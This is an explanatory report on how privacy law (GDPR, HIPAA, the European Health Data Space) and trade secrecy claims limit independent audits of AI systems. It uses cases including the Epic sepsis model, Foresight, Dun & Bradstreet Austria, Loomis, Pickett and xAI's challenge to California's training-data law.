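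An independent auditor who is neither a provider nor a deployer probably cannot rely on the exception. An audit firm working for a provider as its processor could use the data under the provider's permission. But the original version of the exception barred other parties from accessing the sensitive data, and a strict reading of such a condition could exclude hired auditors too. The exception therefore mostly helps companies test themselves. It would not cover the self-harm study unless the team was asking whether the chatbot treated some groups of users worse than others.

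### Proposals to change the research rules

The Digital Omnibus proposal that would amend the GDPR could settle who counts as a researcher. The European Commission's proposed definition is close to the EDPB's factors, includes research that supports innovation, and allows a commercial aim. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes how the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file have since proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest and drops the reference to commercial interests.

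Some amendments would confirm that testing and validating AI systems can be research. This would help auditors, whose work is mostly testing AI systems. Other amendments would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI from what counts as research. An outside audit is none of these, but a developer that uses the results to improve a model might argue that the audit is part of development. Wyber, writing from the perspective of a group that represents researchers and libraries, prefers a definition in the statute to leaving regulators and courts to decide each case.

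Member states' first draft appeared to drop the definition, as EDRi noted with approval, but the Council presidency later introduced a new proposal because several delegations had asked for one. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, lists a common definition, a rule that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose without further requirements, and an exemption from informing people when a controller reuses their data for research. The exemption could close the gap in Article 13, so that the chatbot developer would not have to notify its users.

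A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also contains a new exception to Article 9 for developing AI. It covers sensitive data that remain in training or test data, or in the model itself, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. It does not cover sensitive data that people give a system in use, so it would not help auditors who need chat logs. It could also make training data harder to audit, because a developer that cannot remove the sensitive data without disproportionate effort would have to protect them from being "disclosed or otherwise made available to third parties". Unless the final law allows for audits, a developer could cite those words to refuse an external auditor.

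In late November, with negotiations still to come, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for research to be defined by how it is done rather than by its expected use. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, also wants the definition to include reproducibility research, which repeats earlier work to check it. Many audits repeat a developer's own tests for the same purpose. Under the EDPB's sixth factor, a developer could object that such an audit adds nothing new.

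### Whether companies use the GDPR as a pretext

Critics accuse companies of citing privacy law to avoid scrutiny. This is hard to prove, because a company that wants to hide a fault and one that fears a fine will send the same refusal. But some refusals are easier to justify than others. A developer that says the GDPR forbids all sharing with researchers is wrong, because research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected and carries significant weight as a legitimate interest. A developer that withholds identifiable self-harm logs because no national law permits their disclosure may well be right, but the GDPR is a poor reason to withhold totals that identify nobody. Suspicion is also reasonable if a developer trains its models on the same conversations it calls too sensitive to share with a university under strict safeguards.

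Such privacy claims can be unfounded. In the United States, for example, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts on its site in 2021, citing its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the Commission replied that the settlement did not bar the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

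Companies say they will be blamed if a recipient misuses the data. The standard example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz app, which also gathered information about quiz takers' friends. Facebook's terms forbade passing the data on. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 after an investigation prompted by the scandal.

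Under the GDPR, a developer that shares data is liable for its own violations, such as disclosing the data without a legal basis or sending the files insecurely. It is not automatically liable for everything a recipient does. An independent university, for example, is a controller and answers for its own misuse of the data. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can also owe compensation for harm unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

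The liability argument is therefore overstated, but developers do have an incentive to refuse access. A developer that shares data takes on legal costs and some risk of a fine, whereas the GDPR does not penalise it for turning a researcher away. A more flexible reading of the research rules reduces those costs and risks but gives the developer no reason to share. The Cambridge Analytica case is also a weak argument against supervised research. Facebook had let an app developer take copies of the data and relied on its terms to control what happened next. No one outside the company had to approve the project first, as a national authority must now do when researchers seek platform data under the Digital Services Act.

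## Health privacy rules and the testing of medical AI

Hospitals use AI to predict which patients will get worse, to read scans and to draft notes. To test such a tool, an auditor usually needs patients' medical records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. In the EU, the GDPR's rules on special categories of data cover those records whoever holds them, while in the United States HIPAA protects them only when certain organisations hold them.

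### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers who bill electronically, a group that includes nearly all hospitals. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors who handle patient data for them. Identifiable health data held by any of these organisations are protected health information.

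HIPAA does not cover an AI developer merely because its product concerns health. A company that runs warning software and handles patient data for a hospital is covered by HIPAA as a business associate, but a company that offers a symptom checker directly to the public usually is not. HIPAA also does not bind journalists, most researchers who work outside a health system, or patients, who may give their own records to anyone.

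The Privacy Rule requires disclosure only to patients and to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces it. Auditors without some other legal power to obtain records therefore need a hospital or insurer willing to share them. A developer that holds records as a hospital's contractor generally cannot pass them to an auditor unless its contract with the hospital allows it.

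### How an outsider can get patient records

Suppose an auditor wants to test software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. The auditor needs the software's scores, the time of each score, and enough of each patient's record to work out when sepsis began and when doctors noticed it.

If a patient signs an authorisation that names the data, the recipient and the purpose, the auditor can receive that patient's complete records, including doctors' notes. But the audit has to leave out every patient who refuses or never replies. A representative can sign for a patient who has died, but someone has to find the representative first, and a sepsis audit that misses many of the deaths is of little use. Collecting signatures for tens of thousands of hospital stays is also rarely practical.

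An institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people, can waive the need for authorisation. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the identifiable data. The researchers also need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible. An auditor with a waiver can get exact times and free-text notes for every patient, including those who died. But the waiver is only for research, which HIPAA defines as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a confidential check of one hospital's software may not qualify. Even with a waiver, the hospital can refuse to share the data.

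A hospital needs neither authorisation nor a waiver to give researchers a limited data set. The hospital must remove names, street addresses, phone numbers, medical record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may keep dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients. This suits the sepsis audit fairly well because the data can still include times. In practice the auditor often doesn't get the free-text notes, since a name or phone number can appear anywhere in them. Without record numbers, the auditor also has to ask the hospital to look up any doubtful case.

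HIPAA no longer applies once a hospital has de-identified the records. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes the two permitted methods. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify someone from the rest. These identifiers include every part of a date except the year, and most locations smaller than a state. According to HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the hospital must also remove identifiers from free text.

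An auditor who knows only the year cannot tell whether a warning came before or after the diagnosis. The hospital can solve this by converting times into intervals, such as hours since admission, before it deletes the dates. Without the dates, however, the auditor still cannot tell whether accuracy fell after a software update or during a flu season.

Under the other method, expert determination, a qualified expert applies statistical methods and documents that the risk of identification is very small. The expert can keep details that the safe harbor requires to be removed, so how much information the auditor loses depends on the expert's judgement.

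Finally, the hospital can hire the auditor as a business associate. HIPAA lets hospitals use records without patients' permission to assess the quality of their own care, and contractors may do this for them. Such an auditor can see names, notes and exact times, and can combine data from several client hospitals to compare them. But like a processor under the GDPR, the auditor gives up independence. It cannot reuse the records for a study of its own unless the contract and one of the other routes allow it.

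### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers at the University of Michigan carried out an audit like this on a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues published the audit in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

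Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks two patients in the right order:

AUROC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀),

where *s*₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and *s*₀ that of one without, and ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. MedCity News (2021) described this as classifying 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure.

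The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases at its alert threshold and correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. It raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but identified only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. These codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began because hospitals normally assign them after the patient has left. The Michigan team instead used clinical signs recorded during the stay.

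A team outside a hospital would have struggled to do this study. The model ran inside the hospital's record system, so outsiders could not query it, and the same system held the treatment and test results needed to check its scores. The researchers could compare the scores with what happened to patients without seeing the model's code, but they needed an employer that held the records and would let them publish.

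Many hospitals have nobody to do this work. An editorial quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* urged health systems to employ data scientists who can test these models on local patients. It also warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible, which would leave hospitals more dependent on what developers publish.

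Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more complex method, based on a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. The old model kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new one did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, for which the paper cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

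To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
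| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Most alerts were false even though the model ranked patients well, because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not have it. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

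*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, criticises studies that count only one result per patient, since the model produces new scores throughout a stay. Wong and colleagues calculated results both per patient and per score. Only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis.

Local training makes it harder to generalise from any of these results. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version has fixed coefficients and the second is trained locally. Hospitals that use the second version are running different models under one name, so an audit of the model at Emory is weak evidence of how well the one used at a hospital in Ohio performs. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test its own model.

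Privacy rules did not prevent this larger study. The review board at each site waived consent, and each team analysed its own patients' data and shared only the results, so none of it moved between sites. But this design works only for institutions with research staff. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

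### The European Health Data Space

The EU is setting up a system that will let auditors apply for health data without having to find a willing hospital. Under Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, each member state will have at least one health data access body. Auditors will apply to this body for a permit, and if it grants one, hospitals and other data holders must supply the data.

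The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems, according to A&O Shearman. The regulation treats this as scientific research in health and care, so the auditor has to present the audit as research that benefits patients or the health system. It prohibits some other uses, such as setting insurance terms for individuals or advertising to them. Commercial secrecy may still complicate draft permits, and TEHDAS2, an EU project helping to prepare the system, offers access bodies guidance on protecting trade secrets in the data.

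The regulation provides an EU-level exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, so auditors will depend less on whether national law permits their research. They still need a legal basis under Article 6, and member states can set stricter conditions for some data, such as genetic data.

Applicants will receive anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if they can show that anonymised data is not enough. The sepsis audit would probably qualify for pseudonymised data, because it needs detailed individual histories. Auditors must work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data, such as tables of error rates. They could publish how often a model missed sepsis in women over 80 but could not take the women's records away for others to check. An auditor who fine-tuned a model on the records might also have to leave the model behind if it could reveal personal data. Patients can opt out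 of having their data reused, which could bias the results if many do.

A permit gives an auditor access to records but not necessarily to the AI system. If a hospital has used the system and stored its scores, the auditor can repeat what the Michigan team did. Otherwise the developer has to let the auditor run the model in the secure environment, and the regulation gives auditors no general right to demand this.

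None of this is available yet. The regulation came into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Most of the rules on reusing data take effect on 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomic data, follow in 2031. Cuatrecasas expects the last phase in 2034.

### The dispute over Foresight

England already has a central system of this kind, and a dispute over one AI model shows how the purpose for which data was originally collected can block later work. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a controlled computer system for research. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*,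 the records cover about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, with names and other direct identifiers removed.

King's College London announced the project in May 2025. Within a month, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent family doctors, objected that they had not known about it. The training data included family doctors' records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the two bodies' joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

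NHS England also defended the work, telling Digital Health News that a data sharing agreement covered the project, that a group representing family doctors had reviewed the agreement, and that staff checked all results before release (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The project's research register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, describes a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". But NHS England's case study also mentions planning, rare diseases and a future beyond Covid-19. Whether the training was lawful depended largely on which description was right.

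The fullest account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a campaign group that had complained to the ICO about the project. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. It also found that the controller was NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, the institute whose data centre had arranged access. The ICO does not appear to have published its report, and its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (September 2025) records that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. medConfidential says that the government has since authorised wider use of the Covid-19 dataset, but that Foresight remains paused.

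Nobody outside the project can now check how well the model works. medConfidential quotes a preprint from August 2026 in which the researchers write that they had trained several versions and calculated performance figures before they lost access. They had not yet asked to export those figures. NHS England says on its page that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but no public evidence supports this claim.

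An outside audit would be difficult even without the pause. *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides from the research team (Ellershaw, 2025), explains that the model and its predictions must stay in the secure environment under the same data sharing agreement as the records. This restriction is justified because the model might have memorised details of individual patients, and DESIblitz reported when the model launched that the team had not tested for this. An auditor would need access to both the model and the training records to test for memorisation properly, so the restriction also makes it hard to find out whether the model could leak patient data.

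medConfidential, a critic of the project, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers can test any useful model inside the secure environment and release only the findings. That would allow an audit, provided NHS England approved the auditor and the purpose.

### Consumer health chatbots

When someone asks a hospital's chatbot about chest pain, the log is protected health information under HIPAA. If they ask a general-purpose chatbot instead, HIPAA usually does not apply, even if they paste in their test results, because the developer is not acting for a provider or insurer. The developer can then share the conversation without a HIPAA authorisation or waiver, although other laws limit what it may disclose. It can also refuse to share the conversation.

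The developer's own privacy policy matters most, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice. A developer that has told users it will share chats only with its service providers would take a legal risk by giving identifiable logs to an independent university, even for a useful study.

Some health apps also fall under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers electronic health records that people manage themselves and that can draw data from several sources. A chatbot that combines a user's medical records with readings from a smartwatch could qualify. The rule treats any disclosure the user did not authorise as a breach, so sharing identifiable logs with an auditor could oblige the company to notify users and the FTC. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a drug discount company that had shared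 users' health data with advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

State laws add conditions. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires separate consent before a company shares consumer health data, including health information the company infers about people. The act exempts some research under federal rules for human subjects, so a university with an approved study may get data more easily than a journalist or campaign group.

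Auditors can get chats without going through the developer by asking users to export and donate them, though volunteers may not be typical users. Test questions can reveal dangerous advice but not whether anyone followed it. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot's advice led people to delay treatment has to link their chats to their medical records, which HIPAA does protect. The simplest way is to recruit users who will donate their chats and sign an authorisation for their hospital to release their records.

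## Trade secrecy as a ground for refusing access

Even when privacy law allows a developer to share information with an auditor, the developer can refuse by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It can make this claim about material that does not concern identifiable people, such as a model's weights or the developer's method of cleaning data.

### The legal test

EU law takes its test from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

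- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A collection of entirely public items can still qualify as a trade secret, because the first condition also covers how the items are put together. In the US, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's trade secrets law apply much the same test. Companies do not have to register trade secrets in the EU or the US, so nobody checks a claim of secrecy until it reaches a court or an authority. An auditor who is refused access may have no way to bring the claim there.

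A company can share its own trade secrets with anyone it likes. A developer can therefore show an auditor its model weights, which stay secret if the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement. Chat logs are different because the developer cannot waive its users' rights over them. When a developer says it is not allowed to reveal its own trade secrets, it has usually chosen not to. The main exception is information it holds in confidence for someone else, such as a dataset it licensed on secret terms.

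According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the European Union's Directive also lets anyone uncover a trade secret through independent discovery or by studying or testing a publicly available product. An auditor may therefore work out a chatbot's hidden rules from its answers, though the developer's terms of use may forbid some kinds of testing. Article 5 of the Directive also protects people who disclose a secret while exercising their freedom of expression, or who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. US federal law is narrower and mainly protects people who report a suspected offence in confidence to an official or a lawyer. These exceptions can help a journalist who already has a leaked file, but they do not require the company to provide one.

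### Which parts of an AI system qualify

| Information | Why it may be a trade secret | Where the claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rivals cannot see how the developer selected and cleaned it | Much of the text is public |
| Data sources | Rivals could copy an unusual source | Many developers use the same sources |
| Weights | They are costly to produce, and anyone who has them can run the model | The developer has published them |
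| System prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model) | They show how the developer shapes the product | Users can sometimes get the model to repeat them |
| Interaction logs | A large collection shows what customers want | Each user already knows their own chats |
| Internal test results | They show which methods worked | A finding that a product is unsafe is of little use to a rival |

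xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the fullest public argument for treating training data as secret in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against California. It claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of developers training models on legal texts. Most would use the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could build a better model, and would lose that lead if rivals learned of the source. To show that it takes reasonable steps to keep this information secret, xAI cites confidentiality agreements with all employees, access limited by role and time, and simulated security breaches.

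Internal test results are harder to classify. A finding that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice matters mostly to customers and regulators, so its commercial value does not come from being hidden from competitors. But under the Directive's preamble, information can have commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. A developer could use that wording to claim secrecy for a result that is merely embarrassing.

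### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice decided what happens when a company cites trade secrecy against a person's rights under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy.

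CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from adding to what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

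The agency lost in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision too. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court concluded that the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

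The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one she had been shown, the agency also had to explain the difference.

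Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data wherever this would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected that rule because the GDPR requires someone to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body needs the material to judge how sensitive it is and how much the person needs it, and then decides how much the person may see. In CK's case there was also reason to doubt whether the agency's account was true, and the agency could hardly settle that question itself.

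The judgment does not settle the procedure for consulting an authority. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, further questions are likely about when and how companies should do so, and authorities will have extra work.

A company can therefore no longer settle a dispute with an individual just by claiming trade secrecy. But Article 15 gives people access only to information about themselves, so a researcher cannot use it to obtain data about others. A researcher could ask hundreds of rejected applicants to request explanations and then compare the answers, but an explanation short enough for a customer will rarely include the formula or the error rate. The list of other people's scores would be more useful for an audit, but an authority could examine it without showing any of it to CK.

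### Secret software in US criminal cases

US courts have faced a similar conflict in criminal cases, where the defendant's liberty is at stake, and have disagreed about whether the defence may inspect the software.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica later investigated, rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's validity because the method was secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the sentence. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the tool's developer had said he did not design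 it for sentencing.

The court required future scores to come with warnings. According to CloudNine, a legal technology company, judges must be told that the developer has cited trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. These warnings give judges a reason to be careful but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

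A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional analysis linked him to DNA on a ski mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for it. Prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program from the company Cybergenetics that interprets small or mixed samples. It calculates a likelihood ratio,

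LR = P(*E* | the suspect contributed) / P(*E* | an unrelated person contributed),

where *E* is the DNA data from the sample. A high ratio is evidence that the suspect's DNA is present, and TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns.

The defence asked for the source code and the records of its development. Its expert explained that such programs combine many statistical models, with dozens or hundreds of parameters that each affect the result, so a programming error could produce a misleading ratio. Cybergenetics' co-founder had taken part in the existing validation studies, and none of those studies had independently checked whether the code implemented the method correctly. Cybergenetics objected that the code was a trade secret, as Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) recounts, and the trial judge refused access.

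The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the defence could inspect the code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. It reasoned that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing confidential information, not to hide relevant evidence from a defendant. It also noted that outside experts had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser used in New Jersey, and that a review had shown that a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, and used in thousands of prosecutions, was unreliable.

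To get access under this ruling, a defendant has to show a particular need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, and whether a protective order can keep the code safe. Courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

The two cases had different results partly because the Wisconsin score was one consideration at sentencing, whereas the New Jersey judge had to decide whether a new scientific method was reliable enough to use as evidence. An audit may be possible without the code. ProPublica could study COMPAS's error rates because it had thousands of defendants' scores and later criminal records. A crime scene sample has no later outcome that would reveal a wrong answer, so inspecting the program matters more. Even after inspecting it,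 the expert can tell people outside the case only what the protective order allows.

### Laws that require publication

Some laws require developers to publish information whether or not anyone is in dispute with them. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* (Dehshiri, 2025) explains that the European Commission's template covers the most relevant web domains, the period of collection and a general description of the content. Providers do not have to list individual pages or give a detailed breakdown. Regulators can see fuller documentation but must keep it confidential.

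If a summary names x.com as a major source for 2021 to 2023, someone who posted there in those years can suspect that the developer used their posts but cannot confirm it.

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since January 2026 for generative AI systems released since 2022. It lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information. The disclosures can be very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users.

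xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited summary the next day. It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general and not its own secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap. The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily. He thought xAI had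 a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but that was not enough to block the law.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. California argues that xAI still has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish, while xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could set a precedent that weakens or invalidates transparency laws across the country.

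A second California law, SB 53, deals with secrecy by allowing redactions. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report on each new model, and the largest of them must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing and read the stated reason, but the developer initially decides what is secret, and no independent body has to approve that decision before publication.

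### Whether secrecy should give way to oversight

The main argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. xAI argues that companies will spend less on finding good data if rivals can copy the results for nothing. It adds that consumers care how well a model performs, not what went into it, so competitors would benefit most from disclosure. Judge Bernal was not convinced that the information would be useless to consumers.

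Security is also a reason to keep some information from the public. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. A list of the websites a developer regularly scrapes could help an attacker plant misleading text in future training data, and a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help someone use those abilities.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief supporting California, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), replies that large technology companies control what people can learn about systems that affect what they read and hear. The New Jersey judgment gives more direct evidence for disclosure because it cites reviews that found errors in software courts had already relied on.

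These arguments for secrecy are much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. An auditor who examines weights on the developer's premises does not give rivals a copy. Developers can reply that each additional person with access raises the risk of a leak, and that an auditor may later work for a competitor. These are good reasons to choose auditors carefully and limit what they can take away, but not to refuse all of them. With confidential inspection, however, the public has to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

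It is less clear how much harm publication does. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, says Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. This may mean developers can describe their data without losing an advantage, or that they can comply with summaries too vague to help rivals or auditors.

The result also depends on who has to justify their position. xAI had to identify its secrets, and Pickett had to show why he needed the code. In CK's case, the company had to submit the disputed material to someone who could check it. A researcher who simply writes to a developer has no such procedure, so the developer can call everything a trade secret without identifying any of it.

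### When companies claim both privacy and secrecy

Many audits need both personal data and trade secrets. To check whether a lender's model is biased, an auditor may want applicants' records, which are personal data, and the scoring method, which the lender regards as secret. Resolving either the privacy or the secrecy objection often leaves the other in place. If the auditor offers to accept anonymous totals, the lender can still object that its approval rates are commercially sensitive. A confidentiality agreement may address that concern, but privacy law still applies to the applicants' records.

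Giving auditors coded records in a controlled system, under a confidentiality agreement, could meet both privacy and trade secrecy objections. But auditors can propose this only once they know which objection applies to which item, and they can't learn that from a blanket refusal. SB 53's requirement to describe each redaction would be a useful model for such refusals. Researchers who request platform data under the EU Digital Services Act can also face both objections.

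The same security measures can support both a privacy claim and a trade secrecy claim. A developer that restricts access to chat logs by role is protecting its users, as the GDPR requires, and also creating evidence that it took reasonable steps to keep the logs secret. Both claims can be true, but good privacy protection does not prove that the logs have commercial value because they are secret.

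Secrecy can also disadvantage the people whose data the developer holds. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. Someone who wants a developer to delete her old posts must first find out whether it has them, and the summary required by the AI Act may show only that it scraped the website. She can ask the developer directly under the GDPR, but Dehshiri notes that AI companies often argue they don't have to keep or obtain extra information just to identify someone in their training data.

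## Access compelled by regulators and courts

If a developer refuses a researcher's request for data, the researcher usually has to accept the refusal. A regulator can order the developer to hand over the information and fine it for not doing so, and a judge can order it to give evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. Neither has to accept the developer's claim that privacy law or trade secrecy forbids disclosure. In the EU, a duty under EU or national law to disclose personal data also gives the developer a legal basis under the GDPR for disclosing it, although sensitive data still require an exception under Article 9.

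### Regulators and high-risk systems

The textbook chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that data protection authorities can already audit companies and order them to provide "any information" the authorities need for their tasks, and that these powers cover the use of personal data to train AI. But the authorities enforce data protection law, so they cannot use these powers to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

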